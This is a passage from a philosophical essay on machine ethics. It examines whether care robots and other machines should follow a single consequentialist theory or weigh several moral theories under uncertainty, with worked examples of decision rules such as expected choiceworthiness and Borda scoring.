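A theory with a single value can still leave no action obligatory, because two actions can tie for the best total. Suppose the care robot uses the utilitarian formula to decide what to do about the missed pill. Reporting the missed dose is certain to spare the resident two days of mild pain (1 × 2 × 1 = 2) and to cause her one day of mild distress (−1 × 1 × 1 = −1), so its total is 1. Reminding her again has a 50 per cent chance of sparing her the pain (1 × 2 × 0.5 = 1) and causes no distress, so its total is also 1. Neither action is therefore obligatory, and such ties will not be rare when the inputs are this rough.

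Careful statements of the theory allow for this. Rosenqvist (2020), in *Hedonistic Act Utilitarianism*, defines a right act as one that produces at least as much pleasure minus pain as any alternative, so several acts can be right at once. If the machine breaks ties in a fixed order, it will still always return a permissible action. Della Foresta promises an obligatory action, but he probably needs only a permissible one.

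Some consequentialist theories do not rank every pair of outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions self/other utilitarianism, under which one outcome outranks another only if it is better both overall and for everyone other than the agent. Suppose a woman can spare a stranger a headache by taking on a worse one herself. That would be better for the stranger but worse overall, so neither outcome outranks the other. Della Foresta would exclude this theory because it is not impartial, but it judges acts entirely by their outcomes and still leaves some choices open.

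A bigger problem is that impartial consequentialists disagree about what makes an outcome good. *Which consequentialism?* (Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton, 2009) describes these disagreements as "free variables", or choices that the general theory leaves open. LessWrong's *Moral divergence* summarises several of them. Hedonistic utilitarians count pleasure and pain but differ over how much each experience is worth. Preference utilitarians count the satisfaction of preferences but differ over what a preference is, and over whether it must actually be satisfied or only seem so to the person who has it. All utilitarians must also decide how to compare different people's welfare and whether to add or average it.

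Changing these settings can reverse a verdict. Suppose the resident understands the risks and strongly prefers not to take her pill, although it would reduce her pain. A hedonistic robot may be obliged to report her and a preference-based robot to leave her alone, even though both are consequentialist, impartial and decisive.

One reply is that the differences matter little in practice, since people who hold different consequentialist theories mostly behave alike. According to LessWrong's summary, Shulman and colleagues think it is a mistake to expect the same of machines. Research in psychology suggests that people's moral decisions come largely from unconscious intuitions, and that people often cite theories to justify those decisions afterwards. A human utilitarian who reaches a monstrous conclusion will usually hesitate, but a machine that has only the explicit theory won't, unless its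 designers included something to make it hesitate. Shulman and colleagues therefore suggest that machine ethics should draw on moral psychology.

Della Foresta leaves open which consequentialist theory a machine should use. Someone has to choose one before the machine can return a verdict, and a designer who finds two theories plausible is morally uncertain even if both are consequentialist.

### The value of predictability

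Predictability is worth having. If a care robot behaves in the same way every time, residents can plan around it, engineers can reproduce its faults, and an inspector can work out why it did what it did. But it isn't clear that consequentialism provides the kind of predictability that people want. As Reducing Suffering's *Machine ethics and preference utilitarianism* notes, researchers have often favoured deontological rules for machines because people can foresee what a rule-follower will do, which makes it seem safer. (The article goes on to argue for consequentialism anyway.)

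If a robot's rule is to report every missed dose, a resident knows what will happen when she leaves her pill on the table. Another robot might recalculate everyone's welfare each morning from forecasts of the resident's health and mood and the care worker's workload. It may be just as deterministic, but the resident cannot repeat its calculation, so its behaviour will look erratic to her. Della Foresta objects to improvisation because nobody can foresee the result, and by that standard he should prefer the robot with the simple rule.

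A verdict can also be predictable and wrong. Suppose a company sells 10,000 care robots that all give too little weight to a resident's refusal. They will all override the same kinds of refusal, and the same kinds of people will suffer for it. A consistent error is easier to find than an erratic one, and the company can correct all the robots with one update. These are good reasons to make the robots deterministic, but they do not make the original verdict more likely to be right.

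### What a computer can work out in time

Even with the right consequentialist theory, a machine may be unable to find the best action before it has to act. Stenseke separates the task into predicting each action's outcome and comparing the outcomes. To isolate the comparison, he imagines a machine that can query an infallible oracle about how good any outcome would be. Choosing a single action is then easy, because the machine can check each one in turn and keep the best. Doubling the number of actions roughly doubles the time this takes.

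Real choices often involve plans of several actions, and the value of a plan may differ from the sum of the values of its actions. Calling a nurse and giving first aid may both be good ideas, but whether a patient lives can depend on which comes first. If the machine may use each of *n* actions at most once, there are 2ⁿ − 1 possible plans when order does not matter, and far more when it does. Stenseke gives the totals for four actions, and the others here follow from the same counting rules.

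| Actions available | Single actions to compare | Plans if order does not matter | Plans if order matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 20 | 1,048,575 | About 6.6 × 10¹⁸ |

A computer that checked a billion plans a second would need about 210 years to get through the last of these.

Without an oracle, the machine must also make the predictions. A common tool is the Bayesian network, a diagram of which events influence which, with probabilities attached. In Stenseke's example, the chance of a runaway trolley depends partly on whether the operators are stressed, which depends on the weather and on whether it is a public holiday. Small networks like this are manageable. But computer scientists have proved that, on a standard assumption, no method can calculate exact probabilities quickly for every network, and that even approximating them is hard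 in general.

Rules can take much less computation to apply. Stenseke reports a study by Lindner and colleagues of how hard it is to judge whether a plan is morally permissible. Under two deontological principles, the time needed grew only in proportion to the size of the problem. The utilitarian version belonged to a class of problems that computer scientists believe have no fast general solution. But somebody must first work out which rules are good, and the machine must recognise when a rule applies. "Do not harm others" is fairly easy to translate into avoiding collisions for a car, but much harder to turn into anything definite for a robot in a classroom.

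Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, but this does not rule out useful ones. His results mostly describe the worst case, and he notes that a hard problem is harmless if the machine only faces small versions of it. He also says that an analysis of a particular car would have to start from that car's abilities.

A more radical argument is that a machine might never finish deciding. It relies on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop (the halting problem). Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, imagines a drone that has learned to destroy military targets, limit collateral damage and respect international law. After it locks onto an enemy base, civilians gather near the target, and the drone starts recalculating. If the calculation never ends, the drone will strike,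 because that was the last action it selected. Passamonti argues that no checking program could guarantee in advance that the drone will reach a new decision, and that without this guarantee it is not a moral agent.

Turing's result is too weak to support the argument. No program can determine for every program whether it will stop, but engineers can still prove that some programs will stop, or write one that has to. Passamonti also restricts the conclusion to machines that learn their principles from data, and leaves open how far it applies to machines with written principles, the kind Della Foresta recommends. In the drone's case, much of the danger comes from its default of carrying out the strike. If its designers had programmed it to abort unless it reconfirmed the strike by a deadline, it would have spared the civilians when its calculation failed to finish.

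Rice's theorem extends Turing's result from stopping to any property of what programs compute, provided some programs have the property and others lack it. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) sets out the standard proof. To learn whether program X ever stops, one can write a second program that runs X first and then, if X stops, behaves like a program known to have the property. The second program has the property only if X stops, so a checker that could detect the property in every program would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

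Researchers disagree about how far undecidability results apply to morality. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that we cannot in general use Rice's theorem to determine whether the morality of an arbitrary machine is decidable. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no program can check every AI system, but argue that designers should build systems whose good behaviour they can prove from the start. A neural network with a fixed number of layers always finishes its calculation. An agent that runs the network repeatedly might not, but a limit on the number of steps ensures that it stops.

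Melo and colleagues also propose a filter that replaces any unacceptable output with an acceptable one. They assume that every input has at least one acceptable output. In a real moral dilemma there would be none, so the filter would have nothing to substitute. Their guarantee therefore depends on the same assumption as Della Foresta's, that some right action is always available.

Designers can guarantee that the machine acts by setting a time limit and having it carry out the best plan it has found when the time is up. They usually cannot guarantee that this plan is the one their theory makes obligatory.

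### Heuristics and the human standard

Della Foresta anticipates the objection that a consequentialist machine would have to be nearly omniscient. He replies that critics exaggerate how many facts matter to a moral decision, and that the aim is a machine at least as ethical as a human being. He says people can be consistent consequentialists even though they are further from omniscience than a machine would be. A machine could also use rules of thumb that usually work well, such as concentrating on its immediate surroundings and giving little weight to consequences in the distant future.

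This is a reasonable answer to the demand for omniscience, and some shortcut of this kind is unavoidable. But heuristics can conflict, just as duties can. "Report missed doses" and "respect refusals" might each improve residents' welfare in most cases, but they require opposite actions in the case of the pill. The robot must then either rank its heuristics or calculate the consequences afresh. Ranking them would make it much like the machines with ranked duties, and a fresh calculation would bring back the work that the heuristics were supposed to save. Favouring nearby effects is also hard to reconcile with impartiality. Della Foresta could defend it by arguing that a machine predicts nearby effects more reliably, but not by arguing that people nearby matter more.

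The appeal to the human standard is a bigger problem for his argument. Good nurses sometimes cannot tell which of two duties should prevail, so they ask a colleague or choose the option that is easiest to reverse. If a machine only has to do as well as they do, it doesn't have to return an obligatory action every time.

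## The argument for building moral uncertainty into machines

Della Foresta asks why anyone would design uncertainty into a machine's ethics. Kyle Bogosian had offered an answer in 2017, three years earlier. His argument can be set out in four premises and a conclusion:

1. Informed people disagree widely about which moral theory is correct.
2. So if designers give a machine a single theory, it will probably be the wrong one.
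3. The disagreement also makes it harder for engineers, philosophers and policymakers to work together.
4. Designers can assume that some theory is correct, admit that they don't know which, and have the machine give weight to the judgements of several.
5. So designers should make machines "fundamentally uncertain about morality".

*Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) repeats the points about error and cooperation, and adds that machines that learn only from people are unlikely to resolve dilemmas or politically divisive questions either.

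The first premise is easy to support. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 37 per cent accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, 32 per cent deontology and 31 per cent consequentialism. Respondents could choose more than one. Each of these families contains many rival theories, so any specific theory has much less support than its family does.

The second premise is plausible too, but a machine with the wrong theory will not usually do the wrong thing. Suppose the designers have a credence of 0.4 in the theory they install, and it agrees with all its serious rivals on 95 of every 100 choices a care robot makes. If one of these theories is correct, the designers should expect the robot to act wrongly in at most 3 of every 100 choices (0.6 × 5). Bogosian's argument therefore matters mainly for the few choices where the theories conflict, such as what to do when someone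 refuses a pill.

The point about cooperation is weaker. People who cannot agree on a theory may not agree on credences either. A family who think it is always wrong to override a competent adult may object to a robot that gives their view a credence of only 0.7. In *Ethics and Artificial Intelligence*, which introduces the journal issue that carried Bogosian's article, Boddington, Millican and Wooldridge note that this mathematical approach suits consequentialists, who are more open to compromise than absolutists. A vote might also secure cooperation, without anyone treating the votes as evidence of what is right.

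Vikram Bhargava and Tae Wan Kim made a similar argument about self-driving cars, also in 2017. They argued that the person with the authority to choose a car's ethics may know the relevant facts and the law and still not know whom the car should protect when it cannot avoid a crash. They concluded that the choice should take account of the rival moral views. Their argument applies even if everyone around the designer agrees, because she could still be in doubt.

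### Why moral doubt should affect what we do

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, make the wider philosophical case for moral uncertainty. They think disagreement is only one reason for doubt. Ethics is also difficult, and one mistake in weighing the arguments could lead someone to a completely different view. People are also overconfident. In experiments on factual questions, people who put their chance of error at one in a thousand were wrong 19 per cent of the time. Nobody can run that test on moral beliefs, because there are no agreed right answers, but it would be surprising if people were better calibrated about ethics than about everything else.

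The claim that doubt should change how people act needs its own argument, and MacAskill and colleagues start theirs with a simple case. Jane is choosing between foie gras and a vegetarian risotto, and would enjoy them equally. She thinks animal welfare probably has no moral importance, but she isn't sure. The risotto is better if animal welfare matters and no worse if it doesn't, so it seems that she should order the risotto.

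In a harder case, a doctor named Susan has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a woman, Anne, and a chimpanzee, Charlotte. The whole vial would save Anne but leave her with a disability, or it would cure Charlotte completely. If Susan splits it, both will survive in poor health. Susan has a credence of 0.5 that only human welfare counts and 0.5 that a chimpanzee's welfare counts equally. She has no time to think further.

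| Susan's option | Value if only human welfare counts | Value if chimpanzee welfare counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| Give Anne the whole vial | 50 (the best option) | 50 (50 short of the best) |
| Split the vial | 49 (1 short of the best) | 98 (2 short of the best) |
| Give Charlotte the whole vial | 0 (50 short of the best) | 100 (the best option) |

Splitting the vial is slightly wrong on both views, but either alternative risks a serious wrong. MacAskill and colleagues conclude that Susan should split it, for the same reason that Jill, in Jackson's example, should prescribe the drug she knows is second best. Gambling on a disputed moral view seems reckless, just as it is reckless to gamble with a patient's life when the facts are in doubt.

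They add a variation in which Susan can pay $5 for a letter from her future self, who has thought carefully about chimpanzees and explains her conclusions. Buying the letter seems sensible, but on either view, buying it and then doing the right thing is slightly worse than doing the right thing straight away. The letter's value comes from her doubt about which view is right, so neither view can explain why she should buy it.

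In cases like these, a machine with a single theory will choose the option that theory ranks highest, even if the margin is slight and the option is disastrous according to every rival theory. A care robot whose only theory puts health first might report a missed pill at once, when a second reminder would have been nearly as good for the resident's health and much better for her autonomy.

### The objection that only the true morality matters

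The philosophers Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson deny that moral doubt matters in this way. They hold that what people ought to do depends on which moral view is true, whatever they believe. If a chimpanzee's welfare counts equally, Susan ought to give Charlotte the whole vial despite her doubt.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that "ought" has more than one sense. Susan knows that splitting the vial is not the best option on either view, but she can still conclude that she ought to split it without giving up either view. She must therefore be using "ought" in a different sense. They suggest that this second sense concerns what a rational and morally conscientious person with Susan's beliefs would do.

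Weatherson objects that such a person has the wrong motives, because good people care about helping the needy and keeping promises, while someone who cares about doing right as such makes a fetish of morality. MacAskill and colleagues answer that a good person can care about both. They also point out that Weatherson allows people to avoid an act because it might be cowardice or free riding. Someone who is unsure whether kindness or honesty matters more can be in moral doubt without thinking about "rightness". A robot also has no motives to criticise, so the charge could apply only to its designers.

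Another of Weatherson's arguments concerns self-interest. Bob could stop at an art gallery on his way home. He knows that the art is beautiful but that he won't enjoy it, and he thinks it unlikely, though possible, that seeing beauty is good for him anyway. Weatherson thinks Bob makes no mistake if he walks past, and that doubt about what is moral should matter no more than doubt about what is good for oneself. MacAskill and colleagues reply that Bob could enjoy the time more elsewhere. They offer a better test, in which Charlie is fairly sure that only pleasure makes a life go well, and someone offers him a machine that would give him a slightly more pleasant life in which his friendships and achievements were illusions. Even if Charlie's theory is true, he would be foolish to take the risk of plugging in.

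Harman objects that if doubt can excuse Susan, certainty could seemingly excuse a murderer who sincerely believes he is doing right. Harman argues that people with such beliefs do not care enough about what makes their actions wrong. MacAskill and colleagues agree that certainty alone excuses nobody. They would excuse Susan because she considered the evidence and arguments as well as she could before choosing the option with the least risk of serious wrong.

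The reply about the two senses of "ought" matters most to a designer. If she doesn't know which moral theory is true, she needs an instruction she can program, and nobody can program "do whatever the true morality requires." Harman and Weatherson may still be right about the standard we should finally use to judge a robot's actions. Harman's point about blame also still applies to how designers set the credences. A company that gave a cruel view substantial credence without examining the arguments against it could not excuse the results by saying that its robot was uncertain.

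### Acting on the theory one finds most credible

Designers who are unsure which moral theory is right could still give the machine a single theory, as Della Foresta wants, by choosing the one they find most credible. MacAskill and colleagues call this rule My Favourite Theory. Under it, designers do not have to compare how much is at stake according to different theories, which the philosophers Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman assume is impossible.

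Gustafsson and Torpman defended a refined version in 2014. The simple rule has trouble with ties. John splits his credence evenly between a pro-choice view and a radical pro-life view, so he could sabotage an abortion clinic on Wednesday and punish himself for it on Thursday, following one of his favourite theories each time. Gustafsson and Torpman prevent this by not letting him return to the theory he has violated more recently. The simple rule would also allow Jane to order the foie gras, because her favourite theory permits both meals. In their version, a less credible theory can settle the choice when the more credible ones permit both options, so Jane must have the risotto.

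MacAskill and colleagues think the rule fails anyway, because its verdicts depend on how we count theories. Sophie can kill one person to save ten. She has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism, which requires her to kill, and 0.4 in a theory that forbids it, so under the rule she should kill. She then learns that utilitarianism has two slightly different versions, and gives each a credence of 0.3. Both still require her to kill, but the theory that forbids it now has her highest credence, so under the rule she should not.

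Gustafsson and Torpman reply that two theories count as one if the person is certain that she will never face a situation where they require different things. But people can rarely be certain of that. Suppose Tracy must choose between a larger total benefit shared unequally and a slightly smaller one shared equally. She has a credence of 0.98 in prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. She is unsure how much more, so her credence is spread over 98 versions at 0.01 each, all of which favour the equal distribution. But her remaining 0.02 is in utilitarianism, which is therefore her favourite theory, so she must choose the unequal distribution.

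This objection is strong against the rule as a guide for people, but weaker for narrow systems. Suppose Tracy's 98 versions disagree only about how to divide a national health budget. A robot that hands out pills will never have to do that, so the versions count as one theory for the robot, with a credence of 0.98. The designers would have to be sure what the robot might face, which is more realistic for a pill dispenser than for a general intelligence. Even then, the rule ignores how much is at stake. A theory with a credence of 0.51 would always prevail over one with 0.49, even if an action were only trivially beneficial according to the first and gravely wrong according to the second.

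### Doubt about how to handle doubt

A designer who is unsure which moral theory is right may also be unsure which rule to use under that uncertainty, and then unsure how to choose between such rules. These doubts could continue forever. Sepielli (2018) counts this regress among the three most serious worries about treating moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that although someone could be in doubt at any one level, it doesn't follow that she could be in doubt at every level at once. People soon run out of levels they can understand. MacAskill and colleagues suggest going up to the first level where one has no doubt and following the rule there. Everyone has to rely on some rule in this way, since even "deal with moral doubt however you see fit" is a rule, and it applies to people who reject it.

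In a machine, the designers decide where the regress stops. Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, imagines an all-purpose decision-making system that has to choose a seat-belt policy for people who disagree. Some think a law is morally required because it would save lives, and others think it would violate their freedom. The system could be unsure who is right but sure that a vote should settle it. If people also disagree about voting, the system could treat their opinions about it as evidence, conclude that a vote is probably best, and then hold one. The outcome might be a small fine for not wearing a seat belt. However many levels the designers add, they must choose a rule for the system to apply first, without being certain that it is right.

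So even Bogosian has to build some assumption into his uncertain machine. But this doesn't help Della Foresta, who builds in a whole moral theory. According to Boddington and colleagues, Bogosian admits that his approach will lead to some errors but says there is no alternative. They reply that designers could keep a person involved in the decisions. That person might notice something the designers overlooked, but she would also need a way to act on her own moral doubts.

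### Choosing for other people

Susan has to act at once, and she acts on her own beliefs. The designer of a care robot, by contrast, may have months to consult residents and nurses. The designer can also revise the program later and leave some questions for each resident to settle.

The designer's own credences also have less authority. If she is 90 per cent sure that health matters more than autonomy, it isn't clear why thousands of residents who never chose her should live with the results. Robinson notes that concerns about fair procedure might rule out letting a designer impose her favourite theory. The same concerns apply if she imposes her credences, even though a machine that weighs several theories looks more modest.

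Robinson also distinguishes people's reasons for moral doubt from a machine's. Some philosophers think that people may remain confident in their moral beliefs when others disagree. Even if they are right, a machine may have access to moral truth only through what people tell it, so it might have to be uncertain when its designers don't have to be.

Conversely, a designer can be uncertain and still build a machine that represents no uncertainty, which exposes a gap in Bogosian's argument. She could weigh the rival views herself, decide that two reminders followed by a note in the log would be acceptable on all of them, and program the robot to do that. Her uncertainty would shape what the robot does, but the robot would contain one simple, predictable rule.

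A designer can weigh the competing moral views in advance only for choices she can foresee. If new conflicts keep arising, the machine must weigh the views itself. The case for building moral uncertainty into the machine is therefore strongest for general systems and weakest for narrow ones that face the same few conflicts every day.

### Doubt is not the same as disagreement

Bogosian infers from moral disagreement among people that machines should be morally uncertain. Robinson explains why this step needs an argument. If Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed, their opinions are evidence about a fact. If Carla wants to go skiing and Dan wants to go snorkelling, there is no fact to discover and they need a fair compromise. Designers could respond to moral disagreement in either way, by treating people's moral views as evidence of what is right or by looking for a policy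 that is fair to everyone who holds them.

Other authors also treat moral disagreement as moral uncertainty. *Computer Says I Don’t Know* encodes moral differences within a society as the machine's own moral uncertainty. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) infers moral uncertainty from the lack of consensus in philosophy, then lets the people concerned rank the theories to express either uncertainty or preference. The ranking alone would not show whether someone put a theory first because she thought it was probably true or because she wanted the machine to follow it. Boddington and colleagues similarly object that Bogosian's approach sometimes shifts from the question of what is morally best to the political question of how to settle the claims of people with different theories.

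What a machine should do depends on whether people's opinions are used in a fair procedure or as evidence about what is right. Suppose that 70 of a care home's 100 residents think the robot should respect refusals and 30 think it should override them. If the home wants a fair procedure, it could follow the majority or let each resident choose for herself. If it wants to use the opinions as evidence, the 70 per cent share doesn't by itself justify a credence of 0.7 in the majority's view. Suppose both answers seemed equally likely beforehand, and each resident independently has a 60 per cent chance of being right. Each vote for an answer then multiplies the odds in its favour by 1.5 (0.6 divided by 0.4). The majority has 40 more votes than the minority, so the odds in its favour are 1.5⁴⁰ to 1, or about 11 million to 1. If the residents had all copied their opinions from two newspaper columns,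 the vote would be hardly better evidence than the opinions of the two columnists.

The share of people who hold a view is therefore a poor measure of how likely the view is to be true, though it may be a good measure of how much influence the view should have in a fair compromise. Designers who use these percentages need to explain which of the two they intend to measure.

A machine that treats opinions as evidence can also take account of the stakes. It may follow the minority if, on the minority's view, ignoring it would be a terrible wrong and, on the majority's view, following it would do little harm. In an ordinary majority vote, the minority loses however strongly it objects.

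Robinson thinks designers should choose whichever approach carries the least moral risk, meaning the chance of acting wrongly and how bad that would be. She doesn't think this generally favours treating disagreement as evidence. People can usually agree on how to find out whether a cinema is open, but they often disagree about what counts as good evidence in ethics, so a machine that depends on moral evidence may be especially risky to design.

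### If more than one theory is right

Bogosian also assumes that there is a correct moral theory. Boddington and colleagues think many moral theorists would reject this assumption, which treats ethics as being much like science, on one account of what science is. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 62 per cent of philosophers accepted or leaned towards moral realism, roughly the view that there are objective moral facts, and 26 per cent favoured anti-realism. Robinson says that if there are no moral facts, a compromise may be the only sensible response to disagreement.

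Even someone who believes in moral facts may doubt that a single theory captures them. Yaacov (2025), in *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, argues that morality itself is complex and that several conflicting positions can be acceptable in the same case. In his example, Mr Johnson, who has a severe cognitive impairment, is resisting essential treatment and endangering himself and others. Concern for the consequences favours sedating him at once, respect for his autonomy counts against it, and a virtuous carer would try to keep his trust. Yaacov's robot uses only enough sedation to ease his distress, guides him gently and reassures him. Yaacov thinks a robot that relied on one theory alone could not reach this response.

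A morally uncertain machine might reach the same decision as one built on pluralism, the view that more than one value matters. Robinson compares two people choosing dinner. One thinks that health and taste both matter. The other thinks that only one of them matters but doesn't know which. Both will look for a meal that is healthy and tastes good. An uncertain machine can also give some credence to pluralism itself.

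The two positions differ more about what the robot has done to Mr Johnson. Sedating him overrides something that matters if pluralism is right, but it may override nothing important if a single theory is right.

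## Rules for acting when moral theories disagree

If a robot gives weight to several moral theories, its designers need a rule for choosing one action when the theories conflict. Philosophers have proposed several such rules, which can lead to very different behaviour.

An invented case shows how the rules differ. A resident refuses her medicine, and a care robot can respect the refusal and do nothing more (A), alert a nurse (B), or hide the medicine in her food (C). The robot's designers take three theories seriously. Under a utilitarian theory, the resident's health carries the most weight in this case. Under a theory of rights, a competent adult may refuse treatment. Under care ethics, conduct is judged by how well it maintains caring relationships, so deceiving the resident is a serious breach of trust. The designers assign each theory a credence and score each option from 0 to 100 under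 each theory.

| Theory | Credence | A: respect the refusal | B: alert a nurse | C: give the medicine covertly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.40 | 0 | 80 | 100 |
| Rights-based | 0.35 | 100 | 70 | 0 |
| Care ethics | 0.25 | 100 | 90 | 0 |

Philosophers call a score like this an option's choiceworthiness, meaning the strength of the reasons for choosing it according to one theory. B is not the best option on any theory, but it never scores more than 30 points below the best.

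### Favourites and averages

Under My Favourite Theory, the robot hides the medicine in her food (C), because the utilitarian theory has the highest credence. The other two theories have a combined credence of 0.60, and C is the worst option under both. Gustafsson, who had defended the rule, withdrew his support in 2022. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the rule can recommend a series of actions that is worse in expectation than some available alternative, according to every theory the agent takes seriously.

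Under a rule called My Favourite Option, the robot takes the option most likely to be right. A is the best option on the rights-based theory and on care ethics, so its probability of being right is 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60. The probability for C is 0.40 and for B is 0, so the robot chooses A and respects the refusal. This rule avoids the problem of how to count theories, since splitting the utilitarian theory into two similar versions would leave all three probabilities unchanged. But it doesn't take into account how wrong each option might be. The robot could not choose B even if B scored 99 on every theory and each of the other options scored 0 on at least one.

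The expected choiceworthiness of an option is the average of its scores, weighted by credence:

- **A:** (0.40 × 0) + (0.35 × 100) + (0.25 × 100) = 60
- **B:** (0.40 × 80) + (0.35 × 70) + (0.25 × 90) = 79
- **C:** (0.40 × 100) + (0.35 × 0) + (0.25 × 0) = 40

A robot that maximises expected choiceworthiness therefore alerts a nurse.

MacAskill and colleagues defend this as the default rule because it treats doubt about morality like doubt about facts. One possible objection is that moral truths, unlike the weather, could not have been otherwise, so it makes no sense to give them probabilities. They reply that the thousandth digit of π could not have been otherwise either, but someone who has not worked it out should be willing to pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the digit is 7.

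They also point out that people cannot always tell which kind of doubt they have. Sophie is sure that it would be wrong to eat a person, but she is unsure whether a chicken is a person in the morally relevant sense. Her doubt might be about what chickens experience, or about which experiences matter. If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, she might have to work hard to find out which she had before deciding what to eat. Similarly, designers who hesitate to let a care robot override a mildly confused resident may not know whether they are unsure about her state of mind or about how much understanding a valid refusal requires.

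### Comparing scores between theories

The calculation that favoured B assumes that a point on one theory is worth the same as a point on another. The designers made this look natural by setting the best option at 100 and the worst at 0 on every theory, but the theories themselves don't require this scale. Multiplying all the utilitarian scores by ten would change what the robot does, even though the scores would still represent the same theory. The ranking of the options and the proportions between the gaps would stay the same, just as a distance is the same in metres or centimetres.

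| Utilitarian scores multiplied by | A | B | C | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 60 | 55 | 10 | Respect the refusal |
| 1 | 60 | 79 | 40 | Alert a nurse |
| 10 | 60 | 367 | 400 | Give the medicine covertly |

Philosophers call this the problem of intertheoretic comparisons. It does not always require a precise solution. In this case, B is the best option for any multiplier between about 0.41 and 5.9, so designers who are confident that the right multiplier is in that range can have the robot call the nurse without determining its exact value.

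The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways to compare the choiceworthiness of options across moral theories. The first is to find common ground between the theories. If one theory values only welfare and another values welfare and beauty, it is natural to assume that a unit of welfare is worth the same in both, and to use it as the common measure. This works less well for theories with little in common, such as utilitarianism and Kant's ethics. The second is to assume that all theories rate options on one universal scale of choiceworthiness. Critics doubt that rival theories share such a scale.

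Even theories that have a lot in common can be hard to compare. MacAskill and colleagues consider utilitarianism and a version of prioritarianism that values a life at the square root of its length in years. In their example, a drug would give Annie and Betty, who are the same age, nine more years each. Both theories say that saving both women is twice as good as saving one, which suggests using the value of saving one as a common unit. But the exchange rate this produces depends on the women's age. If they are 16, saving one is worth 9 on the utilitarian theory and √25 − √16 = 1 on the prioritarian theory, so one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian ones. If they are 64, the values are 9 and √73 − √64, or about 0.54, so one prioritarian unit equals about 17 utilitarian ones.

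Some philosophers conclude that theories cannot be compared at all. MacAskill and colleagues think comparisons are often possible, but they offer two other rules for cases where theories cannot be compared.

### Borda scoring

Borda scoring, which comes from the theory of voting, uses only the order in which each theory ranks the options. An option gets one point on a theory for every option that ranks below it, and the robot weights the points by credence. C gets 2 points on the utilitarian theory, B gets 1 and A gets 0. On each of the other theories, A gets 2, B gets 1 and C gets 0. The totals are 1.2 for A (0.60 × 2), 1.0 for B and 0.8 for C (0.40 × 2), so the robot respects the refusal. (The full rule also subtracts a point for every option that ranks higher. This matters when there are ties, but here it gives the same order.)

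MacAskill and colleagues recommend Borda scoring when the theories only rank options. They think Kant's ethics is plausibly like this, because it holds that murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but it makes no sense to ask which gap is larger. Their example is a judge, Julia, who is almost certain that a defendant is innocent but knows that an angry crowd will riot and kill people if she acquits him. She can convict, acquit or order a retrial. Julia has a credence of 0.35 in a theory that ranks convicting first, a retrial second and acquitting last, 0.34 in one that ranks a retrial first and convicting last, and 0.31 in one that ranks acquitting first and convicting last. She would convict him under either My Favourite Theory or My Favourite Option. Borda scoring gives 1.34 for a retrial, 0.96 for acquittal and 0.70 for conviction, so she would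 order a retrial, which seems a much better result.

Many voting theorists prefer methods that compare options in pairs and elect any option that beats all the others. MacAskill and colleagues reject these methods for moral uncertainty because increasing one's credence in a theory can make them switch to an option that the theory considers worse, which never happens with Borda scoring. In one of their cases, a military commander becomes more confident in a theory that ranks arming her soldiers far above bombing an ammunition factory. A standard pairwise method then switches from arming the soldiers to bombing the factory.

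Borda scoring uses only the order in which each theory ranks the options, so the robot loses information about the size of the gaps between them. On the utilitarian theory, alerting a nurse achieves 80 per cent of what covert medication would, but Borda scoring places it halfway between the best option and the worst.

The result also depends on which options are listed. Suppose the designers add a fourth option, D, in which the robot pesters the resident every minute until she gives in. On the utilitarian theory, D is better than A and worse than B. On the other two theories, it is worse than B and better than C. The totals become 1.8 for A, 2.0 for B, 1.2 for C and 1.0 for D, so the robot now alerts a nurse. Adding D changes the choice from A to B even though D is worse than B on every theory.

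Designers also have to turn each theory into a ranking. Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues (2023), in *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, tested Borda scoring with data from the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. They estimated from 51,122 respondents' choices how far each person followed each of six principles, and then compared Borda scoring with a majority vote and My Favourite Theory. Borda scoring did well on average, but the results depended heavily on how they formulated the principles. To apply hedonistic utilitarianism, for example, they counted years of life saved, assuming that children were 10, adults 35 and seniors 60, and that everyone would live to 85. Different assumptions could have produced a different ranking from the same theory.

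### Scaling theories to equal variance

When theories' scores show how much better one option is than another but have no common unit, designers can rescale the scores so that theories with equal credence have equal influence. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed making the distance between the best and worst options equal on every theory. The care robot's scores already have this property, so B also scores highest under his rule, with 79.

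MacAskill and colleagues object that equal ranges can give some theories far too much influence. Suppose Sophie has a credence of 0.99 in a utilitarian theory on which the worst possible act forces 10 billion people to live in agony. Her remaining credence of 0.01 is in an absolutist theory that sorts all acts into permissible and forbidden, and forbids lying. If the two theories have equal ranges across all possible choices, lying is as bad on the absolutist theory as forcing 10 billion people to live in agony is on the utilitarian one. Sophie could not lie to a murderer to save her family, even if her credence in absolutism were one in a hundred million.

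They propose equalising the variance instead, which measures how widely the scores spread around their average. The robot subtracts a theory's average score from each of its scores, then divides the results by the theory's standard deviation, the square root of the variance. The utilitarian scores average 60, so the differences are −60, 20 and 40. Dividing these by the standard deviation of about 43.2 gives −1.39, 0.46 and 0.93.

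| Theory | Credence | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.40 | −1.39 | 0.46 | 0.93 |
| Rights-based | 0.35 | 1.03 | 0.32 | −1.35 |
| Care ethics | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.59 | −1.41 |
| Weighted total | | 0.01 | 0.44 | −0.46 |

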